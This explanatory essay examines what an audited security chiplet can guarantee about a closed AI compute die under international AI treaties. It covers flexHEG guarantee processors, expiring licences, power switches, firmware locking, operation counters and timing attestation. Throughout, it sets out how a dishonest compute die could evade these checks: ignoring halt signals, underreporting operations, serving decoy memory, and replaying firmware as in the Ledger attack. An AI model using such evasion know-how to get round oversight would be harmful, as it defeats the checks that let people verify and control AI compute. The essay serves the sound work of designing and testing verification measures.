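# What an audited security chiplet can guarantee when the AI compute die beside it is closed

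## What is a security chiplet, and what does auditing it leave closed?

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. It looks like one chip but is usually a package, a sealed unit in which several pieces of silicon, called dies or chiplets, share a base and a set of wires. A security chiplet is a small die in this package. It stores cryptographic keys, controls which software may start, and signs statements about the device.

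Some proposals for verifying AI treaties would put a security die of open design next to the compute die, the large piece of silicon that does the AI arithmetic. Rival governments could take apart and study samples of the security die, but not of the compute die. The compute die may still carry out the security die's commands, supply it with information and relay its messages, in which case the value of the audit depends partly on silicon the auditors never examined. Under such a treaty, the host state is the one on whose territory the accelerators run and whose compliance is in question. The verifying state, or a body acting for it, checks that compliance.

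### Inside the package

The compute die is the largest and most expensive piece of silicon in the package, and its makers use the most advanced manufacturing process available. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around it hold the model's weights and intermediate results. Dies and memory sit side by side on an interposer, a layer that carries the wires between them. A passive interposer contains only wires. An active one also contains logic, such as circuits that route data, and manufacturers typically make it on mature 65- or 90-nanometre processes, as Williams, Nabeel and colleagues explain in *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026).

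*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that an H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second to and from memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink (Nvidia's link between accelerators), and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe (the standard connection towards the server's main processor and the wider network). All of these connections end on the compute die. A die added to the package receives none of the traffic unless the designer reroutes the wires through it or the compute die sends it a copy.

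Commercial versions of the security die already exist. An AMD white paper (2024) describes a central "anchor" chiplet that handles power, errors and security controls for everything in the package. Semiconductor Engineering's *From Monolithic SoCs To Chiplets*, an article that promotes Rambus's security products, describes a "Main Security Chiplet". In that design, the manufacturer gives each die a cryptographic identity. At start-up the dies prove their identities, open encrypted channels to one another, and load only firmware (the low-level software that runs a chip) with a valid signature. This guards against counterfeit dies and dies swapped in transit. It offers little against a genuine die whose designer is the adversary, because that die has a valid identity and runs validly signed firmware.

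### The flexHEG proposal

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, applies the idea to states that do not trust each other. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* set out a first public version. A three-part study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA followed in April 2025. Its first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a design with two main components, a guarantee processor that does the checking and a tamper-proof enclosure around both the processor and the AI chip.

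The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world. It encrypts and authenticates the data that leaves the chip, and it signs receipts for pieces of work, showing for instance that devices A, B and C each contributed so many operations to a result K. Guarantee processors can combine these receipts into a more abstract one showing that K took fewer than L operations in total. The verifying state then learns that a model stayed under a cap without learning how the host built it. A signed statement like this, in which a chip reports its identity, software or state, is called an attestation. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the signing key, and they can also trigger the destruction of the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses on it. The processor can also enforce rules, for example by blocking the AI chip unless its owner installs a firmware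 update every three months.

Petrie and Aarne write that the guarantee processor could be a standalone chiplet in future accelerators, a block on another die, part of the memory, a plug-in card, or part of the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of a cluster. They favour the network card for a first version because third parties could fit it to existing machines. Hardware built into new accelerators needs the chip designer's help, and they estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of that work to displace older equipment in frontier AI development. Petrie and colleagues concede that Dalrymple's original vision, a flawless device that enforces agreed rules and never reports to anyone, looks infeasible for early versions. Occasional physical inspections would probably remain necessary.

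### Why auditors can open the small die

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the designer is untrusted, auditors must establish both that the silicon matches the claimed design and that the design contains no backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden function that lets someone get round the protections.

A security die's design is easier to audit because the die has few jobs. It stores keys, signs and checks messages, keeps time, generates random numbers and runs the logic of the treaty's rules. Petrie and Aarne argue that a dedicated guarantee processor can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator and need less performance, and that its makers could publish the design without revealing trade secrets. Designers could start from OpenTitan or Caliptra, which are open-source designs for a root of trust, the component that the rest of a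 system relies on for security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites both as the route to public auditability.

Because speed matters less, a factory can also make the die on an older process. That widens the choice of factories that both sides could agree to watch, and the larger features are easier to photograph. To check the silicon, technicians remove a chip's layers one at a time, scan each with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit from the images and compare it with the published design. This destroys the chip, so auditors can only check a random sample. If an attacker slips *n* altered dies into production and the auditors examine each die with probability *p*, the chance that they pick at least one altered die is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie,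 2025) gives a 63 percent chance with 1,000 altered dies. The same formula gives more than 99.99 percent with 10,000.

Checking sampled chips against the published design can reveal departures from it, but not a weakness in the design itself, which every sample would share. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, both of which were open to inspection. They propose that the two blocs design the security hardware together and justify every choice to each other. If that fails, each bloc could supply its own security processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two outputs differed. They suggest that using two processors might raise the cost of the security hardware from something like 5 percent to 10 percent of the total.

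Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to redo the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it can spot-check results. But each such capability makes the die larger and harder to audit, and the proposals do not quite resolve this conflict.

### Why the large die stays closed

None of this transfers easily to the compute die, partly because of its size. In principle, auditors could rerun the design software on the designer's source files and check whether it produces the same layout. But Baker and colleagues note that the software may not give the same result twice, and that a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, takes a lot of labour and works poorly on complex hardware.

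Trade secrets are another obstacle to opening the compute die. Its design is among the most valuable things its maker owns, and a government in a technological race also has reason to keep a rival's engineers away from it. Baker and colleagues think that disclosure may do less harm than it appears to, partly because thieves have reportedly taken much of the leading designs already. Open-source processors are not a ready substitute, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that they perform far below the best AI hardware. It also warns that building mutual confidence in a data centre's chips might take years of collaboration. Discovering a flaw late would be expensive too, because owners usually cannot repair silicon. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

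Random sampling helps a great deal in auditing the security die, but it helps little with the compute die because that die's design is undisclosed. A scan can show that one compute die differs from the others. But if the designer put the hidden function into the master design, every die contains it and they all look alike, and the auditors have no trusted design to compare them with.

### A test from 1972

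The reference monitor is an old standard in computer security for judging a component like the guarantee processor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described it as a mechanism that allows or denies every attempt by a program to access data. It must meet three conditions: the system invokes it on every attempt, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

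Opening the security die to auditors helps meet the condition that the monitor be small enough to verify. Resistance to tampering depends mainly on the package and the enclosure. Whether the system always invokes the monitor depends on the wiring and the compute die, so an audit of the security die alone cannot settle it. Even a flawless guarantee processor cannot check a computation that is never reported to it. Williams and colleagues point out that a root-of-trust chiplet in a commercial package receives only what the on-package network delivers, so a malicious chiplet can act without being observed by it. Baker and colleagues have a similar worry that an open-source root of trust could be a decoy inside a closed chip, built correctly but not connected to anything that matters.

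What a security die can guarantee therefore depends largely on its placement. A die beside the data path receives only what the compute die sends it. If the security die is in the path, data physically cannot enter or leave the compute die without crossing it. Petrie and Aarne call this arrangement an interlock, and *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) proposes building it into an active interposer.

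The compute die can get round the monitor in three ways, which correspond to three things the security die needs from it.

- **Commands.** The security die may order the compute die to stop, slow down or load only approved firmware. The order has force only if circuits on the compute die carry it out.
- **Reports.** To count operations or identify a program, the security die may read counters, memory contents or a hash of the firmware (a short digital fingerprint). If the compute die produces those values, it can produce false ones.
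- **Traffic.** Messages between the security die and the outside world, or between security dies in different packages, may travel through the compute die, which could drop, delay or copy them. The model's own data may also leave by a link that the security die does not touch.

A compute die is dishonest if someone has made its hardware or firmware do any of this. A hidden function could stay dormant through every acceptance test and then activate on a particular input or date.

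### Who distrusts whom

What each side has to fear depends on where the compute die comes from.

Suppose the verifying state designed the compute die, as it would if the United States were checking American accelerators in a Chinese data centre. The United States would have little reason to think the designer had helped China cheat. It would worry mainly about what China does to the machines in its own buildings, such as replacing their firmware. China, as the host, would fear spying and sabotage. Petrie and Aarne describe overt sabotage triggered by a signal or timer, and covert sabotage that slows development by introducing unpredictable errors, modelled on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The host accepted some of this risk when it bought the chips. But a treaty adds an official channel for reports to leave the building, so the host must also consider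 whether a spying compute die could hide information in those reports.

The positions reverse when the compute die comes from the host state, as with Huawei accelerators in China under American inspection or Nvidia accelerators in the United States under Chinese inspection. The host can pressure its own designer, so the verifying state fears hidden cheating, such as a die that undercounts its work or keeps running when ordered to stop. The host has little to fear from its own compute die, but it may well fear the security die, which foreigners insisted on. The open design helps by letting the host inspect that die. The verifying state can also rule out a backdoor in the security die, but it mainly suspects the compute die, which it cannot inspect, so this case strains the scheme the most of the three.

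The die may also come from a third country, for example when Chinese inspectors check American-designed accelerators in the Gulf. The host then fears spying and sabotage by the designer's government, and the verifying state has to consider that the same government might be helping the host cheat. Neither can compel the designer to disclose anything. Most accelerators have this problem to a small degree, because different companies, often in different countries, design the compute die, manufacture it and supply the memory.

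In all three cases, Petrie and Aarne treat the states in a verification treaty as covert adversaries, which cheat only if they expect not to be caught. A government willing to break the treaty openly would not need to fool inspectors. A covert adversary could still assign hundreds of specialists to cheating, compared with the dozens of employees involved in Volkswagen's emissions fraud, and it may have helped design the hardware meant to restrain it. But an imperfect check can deter it because it has to weigh the chance of exposure.

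### An example fleet

Take a host state with 100,000 accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a treaty that caps any single training run at 10²⁶ operations. The sustained rate is about a fifth of the peak that Petrie and Aarne give for an H100 in 8-bit integer arithmetic. They also use 10²⁶ as an example of a limit at which a flexHEG system would halt a workload. For comparison, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. The whole fleet performs

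100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second,

and reaches the cap in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A tenth of the fleet would need 289 days, and 1,000 accelerators would need nearly eight years.

Breaking the cap in any useful time therefore takes a large share of the fleet. A host that tampered with security dies one at a time would have to alter many thousands, and sampling 1 in 1,000 would very probably expose it. Some other violations need far fewer devices. Aarne and Petrie observe that one compromised device may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model. A hidden function in the compute die's master design reaches all 100,000 packages without anyone having to alter them individually.

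To see what that function could do, we can assume that every security die is genuine and matches its audited design, and that nobody has opened a package since assembly. These assumptions are generous: one expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had got hold of, and Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available. Under these assumptions, the audited part works as its designers intended, and any cheating has to come from the compute die or the firmware that runs on it.

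## Does the compute die have to obey the security die?

Several proposals for switching off AI chips rely on a usage licence, a short signed file that allows one particular chip to do a set amount of work. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version that manufacturers could add through a firmware update to chips already sold. The paper's example licence covers 10¹⁵ clock cycles, about a week's work for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

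In Petrie's design the AI chip checks its own licences. With a security die in the package, and licences that expire on a date, the sequence would run like this:

1. The licensing authority signs a file that names the device, a licence number and an expiry date.
2. The security die checks the signature against a public key in its own memory. It also checks that the file names the right device and that the licence number is higher than the last one, so that nobody can use a licence twice.
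3. The security die's clock reaches the expiry date, and no new licence has arrived.
4. The security die sends a halt signal along a wire to the compute die.
5. A circuit on the compute die, or firmware running there, receives the signal and stops the arithmetic units.

The audit covers everything until the signal leaves the security die, so its result would be the same even if the wire were connected to nothing. A compute die designed to ignore the signal can acknowledge it and keep calculating.

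Petrie lists disabling the halting mechanism as a possible attack and says only that the defences will depend on the implementation. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also warn that an owner who bypasses the mechanism can use the chip without a licence, and they leave the defence to further research.

In the example fleet, the verifying state might refuse to renew the licences on the day a training run reaches the cap. If every compute die keeps running despite the halt signal, the run will reach twice the cap 29 days later, even though all 100,000 security dies worked perfectly.

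### Why licences expire

An expiring licence works as a deadman's switch, because the chip stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that designers prefer this to a stop order because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection. With expiring licences, the host state gains nothing by blocking messages from outside. This gets the decision into the package, but the signal still has to cross from the security die to the compute die.

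The length of the licence also matters, even if the compute die obeys the security die. With three-month renewals, as in the flexHEG studies' illustration, the example fleet could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations on one set of licences, three times the cap. With weekly renewals, it could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵. Petrie and Aarne note that frequent renewals burden the operator, and suggest delivering licences through data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. Licences could then enter a sealed data centre without giving its data a way out.

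### Signals and supplies

A halt signal works only if the compute die acts on it, and the same is true of most other commands in these proposals. O'Gara and colleagues describe throttling actions that would slow or block one capability, such as memory transfers, or all of them at once. They treat Secure Boot, in which a chip will not start with unauthorised firmware, as an extreme case of throttling. All of these measures depend on the compute die to carry them out if the circuits that enforce them are on that die.

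Nvidia's H100 already has a separate security device that checks the accelerator's firmware before letting it start, as Petrie found in the company's product brief. This check works only if the accelerator's designer built it to wait for permission. A designer who wanted to cheat could hide a second copy of the firmware on the compute die and start the die from that copy.

Alternatively, the security die can withhold something that the compute die physically needs. This works only if the compute die can't get it from another source.

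Control of the clock, the regular electrical pulse that keeps digital circuits in step, would not force the compute die to obey. The pulse normally comes from a source outside the die, so a security die could in principle stop it. But the compute die could produce its own pulse with a ring oscillator, a small loop of logic gates that flips back and forth indefinitely. Petrie's 2025 paper cites a random number generator built from such a ring with about 70 transistors, on a chip that may have 80 billion. A clock of this kind would drift, which is a problem for fast links to other chips, but it could keep arithmetic going inside the die.

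Cutting the power works much better. Petrie and Aarne put the power draw of Nvidia's B200 at up to 1,200 watts, which no hidden circuit can generate. The memory and signal wires might carry a trickle of current into the die, enough for a small hidden function but not for training a model. If every power connection to the compute die runs through a switch that the security die controls, the compute die cannot prevent a shutdown. Auditors could check this from the package's wiring without knowing anything about the compute die's design.

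They would have to check the switch as well. If the security die only signals a voltage regulator on the circuit board to shut down, the guarantee depends on that regulator, although a regulator is far simpler than an AI processor. The host could also solder a wire around it, so the regulator has to be inside whatever seal protects the package. Williams and colleagues describe active interposers with built-in voltage regulators, which would put the switch in a layer that both sides could have made at a trusted factory. This can also have engineering benefits. In a design for a 64-core general-purpose processor, it reduced the worst voltage loss on the way to the circuits by 73.7 percent, though an accelerator's power demand would be a harder test.

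Data can work in the same way as power, provided that it has no route into the compute die except through the security die.

The self-destruct mechanisms that Petrie and Aarne propose as a response to tampering also differ in whether they need the compute die's cooperation. In one version, the accelerator's designer scatters antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, throughout the chip and makes it work only while they are in the right pattern. A dishonest designer could build a die that works regardless of the pattern. Another version discharges a bank of capacitors into the chip to burn out its circuits, which requires no cooperation. But it destroys an expensive accelerator, so it makes sense as a response to a break-in but hardly as a response to a late licence.

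### Locking the firmware

The manufacturer could also encrypt the compute die's firmware and leave the key with the security die. This option falls between sending the compute die a request and withholding its power. Without a valid licence, the security die would not release the key, and the accelerator would have no usable firmware at its next start. Petrie and Aarne discuss a version to counter tampering, in which the key depends on the physical state of the enclosure and is lost if someone breaks in.

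The second source here is a copy of the firmware. Petrie and Aarne concede that a sophisticated adversary would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all of its devices, and that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. Signature checks would not prevent this, because the leaked copy is genuine firmware, and neither would separate keys for each device, because every key decrypts the same contents.

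A dishonest compute die could get around the lock without anyone leaking anything, because it must have the decrypted firmware to run it and could store a copy the first time. If the host state can pressure the designer, it can also ask the designer for the firmware directly. The lock also has no effect on a die that is already running, so the security die would still need a way to force a restart.

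Petrie and Aarne mention a variant that locks the accelerator's tuned settings instead. If these differ from chip to chip, one leaked set unlocks only one device. But a host that had the tuning procedure could work out the settings again, and a die built to cheat could store a copy of its own. Firmware locking may well stop a thief or smuggler who has an uncompromised chip and no help from the manufacturer, but it is much weaker against a state that influenced the chip's design.

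### Thousands of switches inside the die

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches* describes thousands of small security blocks spread through the compute die, which is nearly the opposite of using a separate security die. Each block controls a piece of logic the chip needs, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. A block's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to the licensing authority, which signs a licence valid only for that number. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance, then lowers it with each operation until it reaches zero and the logic stops.

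Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. The blocks hold no secrets to extract, because checking a signature requires only the public key, which is part of the circuit. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie points out that the features of the most advanced chips are smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve, and that making thousands of precise edits to each of thousands of chips would be very difficult.

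Each block treats everything outside itself as untrusted, so the security die could at most carry messages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the two approaches: scattered blocks gain strength from redundancy but have no single protective boundary, while a separate guarantee processor is easier to enclose but gives attackers a single target.

That comparison is mainly about attacks on a finished chip. Redundancy protects much less if the compute die's designer is the adversary. The designer could add one hidden signal that sets every allowance to full, or build a second path around each piece of controlled logic. Either change, made once in the master design, would defeat all 10,000 blocks in every chip. Petrie proposes countering such attacks by auditing the chip's layout, checking that blocks control every path, and taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips,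 which would require opening the compute die to the auditors.

Even that might not be enough. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who conclude that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The attacks they consider include malicious circuits in components licensed from other companies and changes to the chemical treatment of individual transistors.

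So the off-switches help mainly when the verifying state trusts the compute die's designer, because the host would then have to defeat the blocks physically.

### Who holds the switch

A working halt mechanism is a danger to the host, because the verifying state could use it to extract trade concessions or to shut down the host's AI industry in a crisis. Such suspicion already exists without a treaty. In 2025 China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that they did, and in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* it opposed kill switches in principle, pointing out that its processors also run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems.

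The usual reply is that several parties should share the power to sign licences. If a treaty names *n* signatories and a licence needs *k* signatures, at least *n* − *k* + 1 signatories must refuse before the chips stop. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of a group of major states could be enough, so that only a unanimous refusal would disable anyone's devices. This protects the host very well, but if the host is in the group, it can sign its own licences for ever and the verifying state can no longer halt the chips.

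With only two parties, the rule must either accept one signature or let each side block the other. A third party makes a two-of-three rule possible, under which the host needs one other state to agree. Two states could still combine against the third, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Petrie's 2024 paper recommends requiring several signatures so that one leaked key cannot produce valid licences, but every extra signature required makes it easier to block licences.

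Aarne and Petrie propose a fallback in which devices would always allow some basic computing, such as work on small clusters or with models already approved as safe. They expect this to be technically very challenging in early versions.

None of these voting rules makes the compute die more likely to obey a halt signal, and a die that ignores the signal makes abuse of the halt power more attractive. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to sign for everyone else's. A state whose compute dies ignore halt signals has such a workaround from the start.

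### Noticing disobedience and preventing it

How much this matters depends on what the hardware must do under the treaty. In an agreement based on verification, the devices supply evidence and governments respond to violations by other means, while in one based on enforcement, the devices themselves block forbidden work. Petrie and Aarne set a much higher standard for enforcement because the host may at some point break the treaty openly and put thousands of specialists to work on its own machines.

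For verification, a compute die that can ignore a halt signal is tolerable if the verifying state would probably notice, for instance from outside signs that the accelerator was still running. A covert adversary that ignored the signal would also risk revealing a hidden function that took years to prepare. But a host that no longer cares about exposure can activate the function across its whole fleet on the same day. Enforcement has to work against that host too, so it needs a power supply with no second source, inside an enclosure that a determined state cannot open. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks enforcement built into hardware among the least mature mechanisms it reviews, with another 18 months to 4 years of development needed and 4 more years before the hardware is widespread.

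Aarne and Petrie think that verification would probably also make a treaty more stable than enforcement would. Under verification, if one side cheats and the other finds out, the other can stop complying at once. Under enforcement, the honest side would first have to break the locks on its own chips while the cheating side was already gaining an advantage. They make an exception for a breach that could do catastrophic damage or win a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could respond, though in 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible.

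## Can the security die believe what the compute die reports?

A security die beside the data path has to get most of its evidence for verification from the compute die. It might request a hash of the firmware, a count of the operations performed, a list of the programs run or a copy of the memory contents. It would then sign the answer for the verifying state.

A valid signature proves that the signer held the security die's private key and that nobody has changed the message since. Because auditors have examined the die that stores the key, the verifying state can be fairly confident about who signed. But if the message reads "this accelerator has performed 10²¹ operations", the security die has only signed a number it received over a wire, without observing the operations. A more accurate message would be "the compute die reported 10²¹ operations". The same limit applies to a commitment,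 a signed hash that fixes data at a given time without revealing it. A commitment shows that the host has not altered the data since then, but the data may have been false from the start.

### Firmware hashes

An accelerator's firmware typically sits in a flash memory chip until the compute die loads it. The security die could read the flash chip and compute the hash itself. That hash would correctly describe the chip's contents, but the compute die could be running something else. Alternatively, the compute die could hash the firmware it is running and report the result, but it could instead store the approved hash and send that every time.

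The usual protection against stored answers is a challenge. The security die sends a fresh random number *r*, and the compute die must return H(*r* ∥ firmware), the hash of the number and the firmware together, which nobody could have computed in advance. A compute die running different firmware can still pass if it keeps a copy of the approved firmware and hashes that instead.

The Ledger Nano S, a hardware wallet (a small device that holds the keys to cryptocurrency), had this weakness. It contains a secure chip that stores the keys and an ordinary microcontroller that runs the screen, buttons and USB connection. At each start, the secure chip had to check that the microcontroller was running Ledger's firmware. Saleem Rashid (2018) explained that the secure chip had no direct access to the microcontroller's memory, so it had to request the entire contents over a slow serial link. Ledger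 filled the empty parts of that memory with random data so that an attacker would have no room for both the official firmware and malicious code.

Rashid still found room for his own code, because the microcontroller held two programs, a bootloader and the main firmware, which both contained identical copies of some standard routines. He overwrote one copy with up to 258 bytes of his code and made the firmware use the other. When the secure chip requested the memory contents, his code sent the intact routine in place of itself. He could then load a modified key-generation program that produced keys an attacker would already know, and use his control of the screen to hide the warning about it. He did not tamper with the hardware, and the product still passed Ledger's own authenticity check.

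Ledger's *Firmware 1.4* (2018) concedes that the check was "not robust enough", but notes that the attack never reached the secrets in the secure chip. The company says it fully mitigated the attack by rearranging the code, randomising the order in which the secure chip reads the memory, and setting time limits for the replies. Rashid was less sure, because a secure chip running at up to 28 MHz now had to time a microcontroller running at up to 80 MHz. Later that year, *MCU Bootloader verification bypass* (2018), by the company's security team, Ledger Donjon, acknowledged another way to install arbitrary firmware on the microcontroller. It argued that this had no security consequence, because the secure chip would still check the firmware and the microcontroller had too little spare memory to defeat the check.

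That defence would be much weaker in an accelerator. The microcontroller had about 32 kilobytes of memory, but an accelerator has tens of gigabytes and could easily hold a spare copy of its firmware. Rashid also worked with honest hardware whose memory size was known, whereas the designer of a compute die could add undocumented memory.

A genuine signature can also come from the wrong machine. Many PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that signs statements about the computer's software. *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack in which an impostor computer forwards each challenge over a fast link to a genuine one that the attacker controls, then passes back the answer. The paper proposes detecting the forwarding by timing the TPM's replies. A security die is harder to separate from the compute die because both are in one sealed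 package, but sharing a package does not enable it to observe what the compute die is running.

### Operation counters

The compute die counts its own operations. When an arithmetic unit completes an instruction, a nearby circuit adds to a counter. Other circuits or firmware on the die collect the totals and put them in a register that the security die can read. The compute die's designer could make the counting circuit skip every second instruction or ignore one type of instruction, or the firmware could halve the total before reporting it.

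Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small control processors on each GPU, and that some of them have access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. Someone who changed the firmware on those processors could therefore falsify several kinds of report at once.

Suppose every counter in the example fleet reports half the true figure. The 100,000 accelerators reach the cap of 10²⁶ operations after 29 days, when the signed log shows 5 × 10²⁵. If the host keeps going until the log shows 10²⁶, the fleet will have performed 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which takes

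2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹ per second) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days.

The host has done twice the permitted work, but the log shows that it complied. Every signature is valid, and taking apart more security dies would not reveal the violation.

Careful bookkeeping between devices does not correct this. Petrie and Aarne describe a scheme in which each security processor keeps a table of every accelerator whose work could have influenced its data, with an operation count for each. Each processor sends its table ahead of any data it passes on, and the receiving processor keeps the higher of the two figures for each accelerator. This avoids counting work twice. If one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total would count the first 2,000 twice and show 5,000 instead of 3,000. The table would be about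 30 megabytes for a million accelerators. But the scheme assumes that each security processor starts with a correct count for its own accelerator, so if every local count is half the true figure, the combined total will be too.

The verifying state could instead count each accelerator as running at its peak rate whenever the power is on. That would need only the security die's clock and a reliable record of when the accelerator had power. At the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the example fleet would use up its allowance in just under six days, after actually performing only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An honest host would lose four-fifths of the computation the treaty permits, and the verifying state would still rely on the designer's figure for the peak rate.

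Petrie and Aarne suggest combining several measurements, since a cheat would then have to falsify all of them. This helps most when the measurements come from different places, but counters, program lists and memory reads usually all pass through the compute die, which could keep its false reports consistent. Power consumption is a better cross-check because a sensor outside the compute die can measure it. If the counters showed half the real work, the fleet would appear to run at about a tenth of its peak rate while drawing the power of a fleet running at a fifth. That mismatch might well prompt questions, although inefficient software can also use a lot of electricity for little arithmetic.

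### Program lists and memory contents

The server's main processor sends an accelerator its work as small programs called kernels. A list of these kernels could help show whether the accelerator was training a model or running one. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might process 10 kernels a second, each taking about a kilobyte to describe. For the example fleet, that comes to a gigabyte a second, or about 5 petabytes over 58 days.

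If the compute die supplies the list of kernels, it can leave some out. A security die in the path could record the kernels as they arrive, but that record would show only what the compute die received. Petrie and Aarne therefore treat kernels as evidence of the work done only if the accelerator can be trusted to follow its instructions. A hidden function could run another program between the listed kernels or in place of one of them.

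Existing software for recording AI training has a similar limitation. Petrie and Aarne describe a system from the company EQTY Lab in which keys in the main processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and another key signs the code and data loaded later. The GPU's key is inside the closed die, so the record is only as trustworthy as that die.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest keeping old logs and searching them again as detection software improves. A covert adversary would have to worry that a better program might one day recognise a disguised training run. This deters cheating if the hardware recorded the run and the host only disguised its purpose, but much less if the compute die never recorded the kernels.

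The compute die could also fake its memory contents, though this looks harder because a training run has to keep its model somewhere. Nvidia allows other devices to read an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory without involving the server's main processor, but these reads still pass through the compute die. The request arrives over PCIe, the die's memory controller fetches the data from the memory stacks, and the die sends it back. A malicious controller could redirect the request to another part of memory that holds a decoy model. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated actor may be able to spoof these reads because they pass through several components. They add that Nvidia's current confidential computing mode, which protects data from the machine's operator, blocks such reads by other companies' devices.

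Petrie and Aarne also discuss Shavit's proposal to take snapshots of memory at random moments and store a hash of each one in secure hardware. During a later audit, the developer hands over the full contents, together with the code and data that explain how one snapshot led to the next. The developer cannot invent a new history at that point, because it would not match the stored hashes. A compute die that returned decoys from the beginning could still pass the audit, but each decoy would have to follow from the one before. To produce them, the host might have to do some real training, especially if auditors recomputed parts of it.

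Designers could put a small processor inside the memory stacks to take snapshots without the compute die's memory controller. Petrie and Aarne report that major memory makers are already trying to add computing ability to high-bandwidth memory, and they consider this memory a promising place for treaty checks. The compute die would then have to keep any decoy in the memory itself, taking up space the host wanted for the real model. Memory-filling challenges could make that space scarcer. But the verifying state would have to trust or audit the memory stacks as well, and it still could not see data held in the compute die's own registers and caches.

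### Monitors stacked on the processor

A security die could also connect directly to wires inside the processor. In *A 3-D Split Manufacturing Approach to Trustworthy System Development*, Valamehr, Sherwood and colleagues (2013) propose stacking a security die from a trusted factory on top of a processor from an untrusted one. Vertical wires between the two would let the security die copy, block or replace signals in the processor. The processor needs a small circuit at each connection. They estimate that 128 such circuits would enlarge a simple processor by about 4.5 percent.

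A signal copied from a wire that the processor needs for its work is better evidence than a number in a register. But the connection circuits are part of the processor, and a dishonest designer could attach them to duplicate wires that carry invented signals. Valamehr and colleagues exclude malicious hardware from their threat model. They write that nobody can yet add a layer to a processor riddled with malicious circuits and expect the combination to be highly trustworthy. *2.5D Root of Trust*, by Nabeel and colleagues, goes further and says that the scheme could fail entirely if someone tampered with the connections inside the processor. Its design puts the monitoring circuits in an active interposer instead.

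*Hardware Trust Implications of 3-D Integration* (Huffmire, Levin and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, starts from the familiar computer security rule that a component is no more trustworthy than the components it depends on. It concludes that a stacked security die can still provide useful services alongside an untrustworthy processor, provided that it does not request services from the processor or wait for it. Even this conclusion assumes that the processor contains no malicious circuits. A security die could keep time or sign messages under these conditions, but it could not count the compute die's operations by reading the compute die's own counters.

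### Answers with a deadline

Timing-based attestation tries to get a trustworthy answer from an untrusted device by setting a deadline. It works as follows:

1. The verifier sends the device a random challenge and starts a timer.
2. The device runs a special program that reads through its own code in an order determined by the challenge and combines what it reads into a checksum.
3. The device returns the checksum, and the verifier checks both the value and the time taken.

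The program's designers make it as fast as they can and leave no part of the processor idle. If someone has altered the code, the device can get the right checksum only by redirecting its reads to a clean copy. That takes extra instructions, so the right checksum arrives late.

*VIPER* (Li, McCune and Perrig, 2011) measured how long a network card took to return a checksum of its own code. A card running unaltered code took 2,202 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The paper also tested two forgeries, one that computed the checksum over a clean copy of the code and one that ran altered code from a different place in memory. Each delayed the answer by more than 280 nanoseconds.

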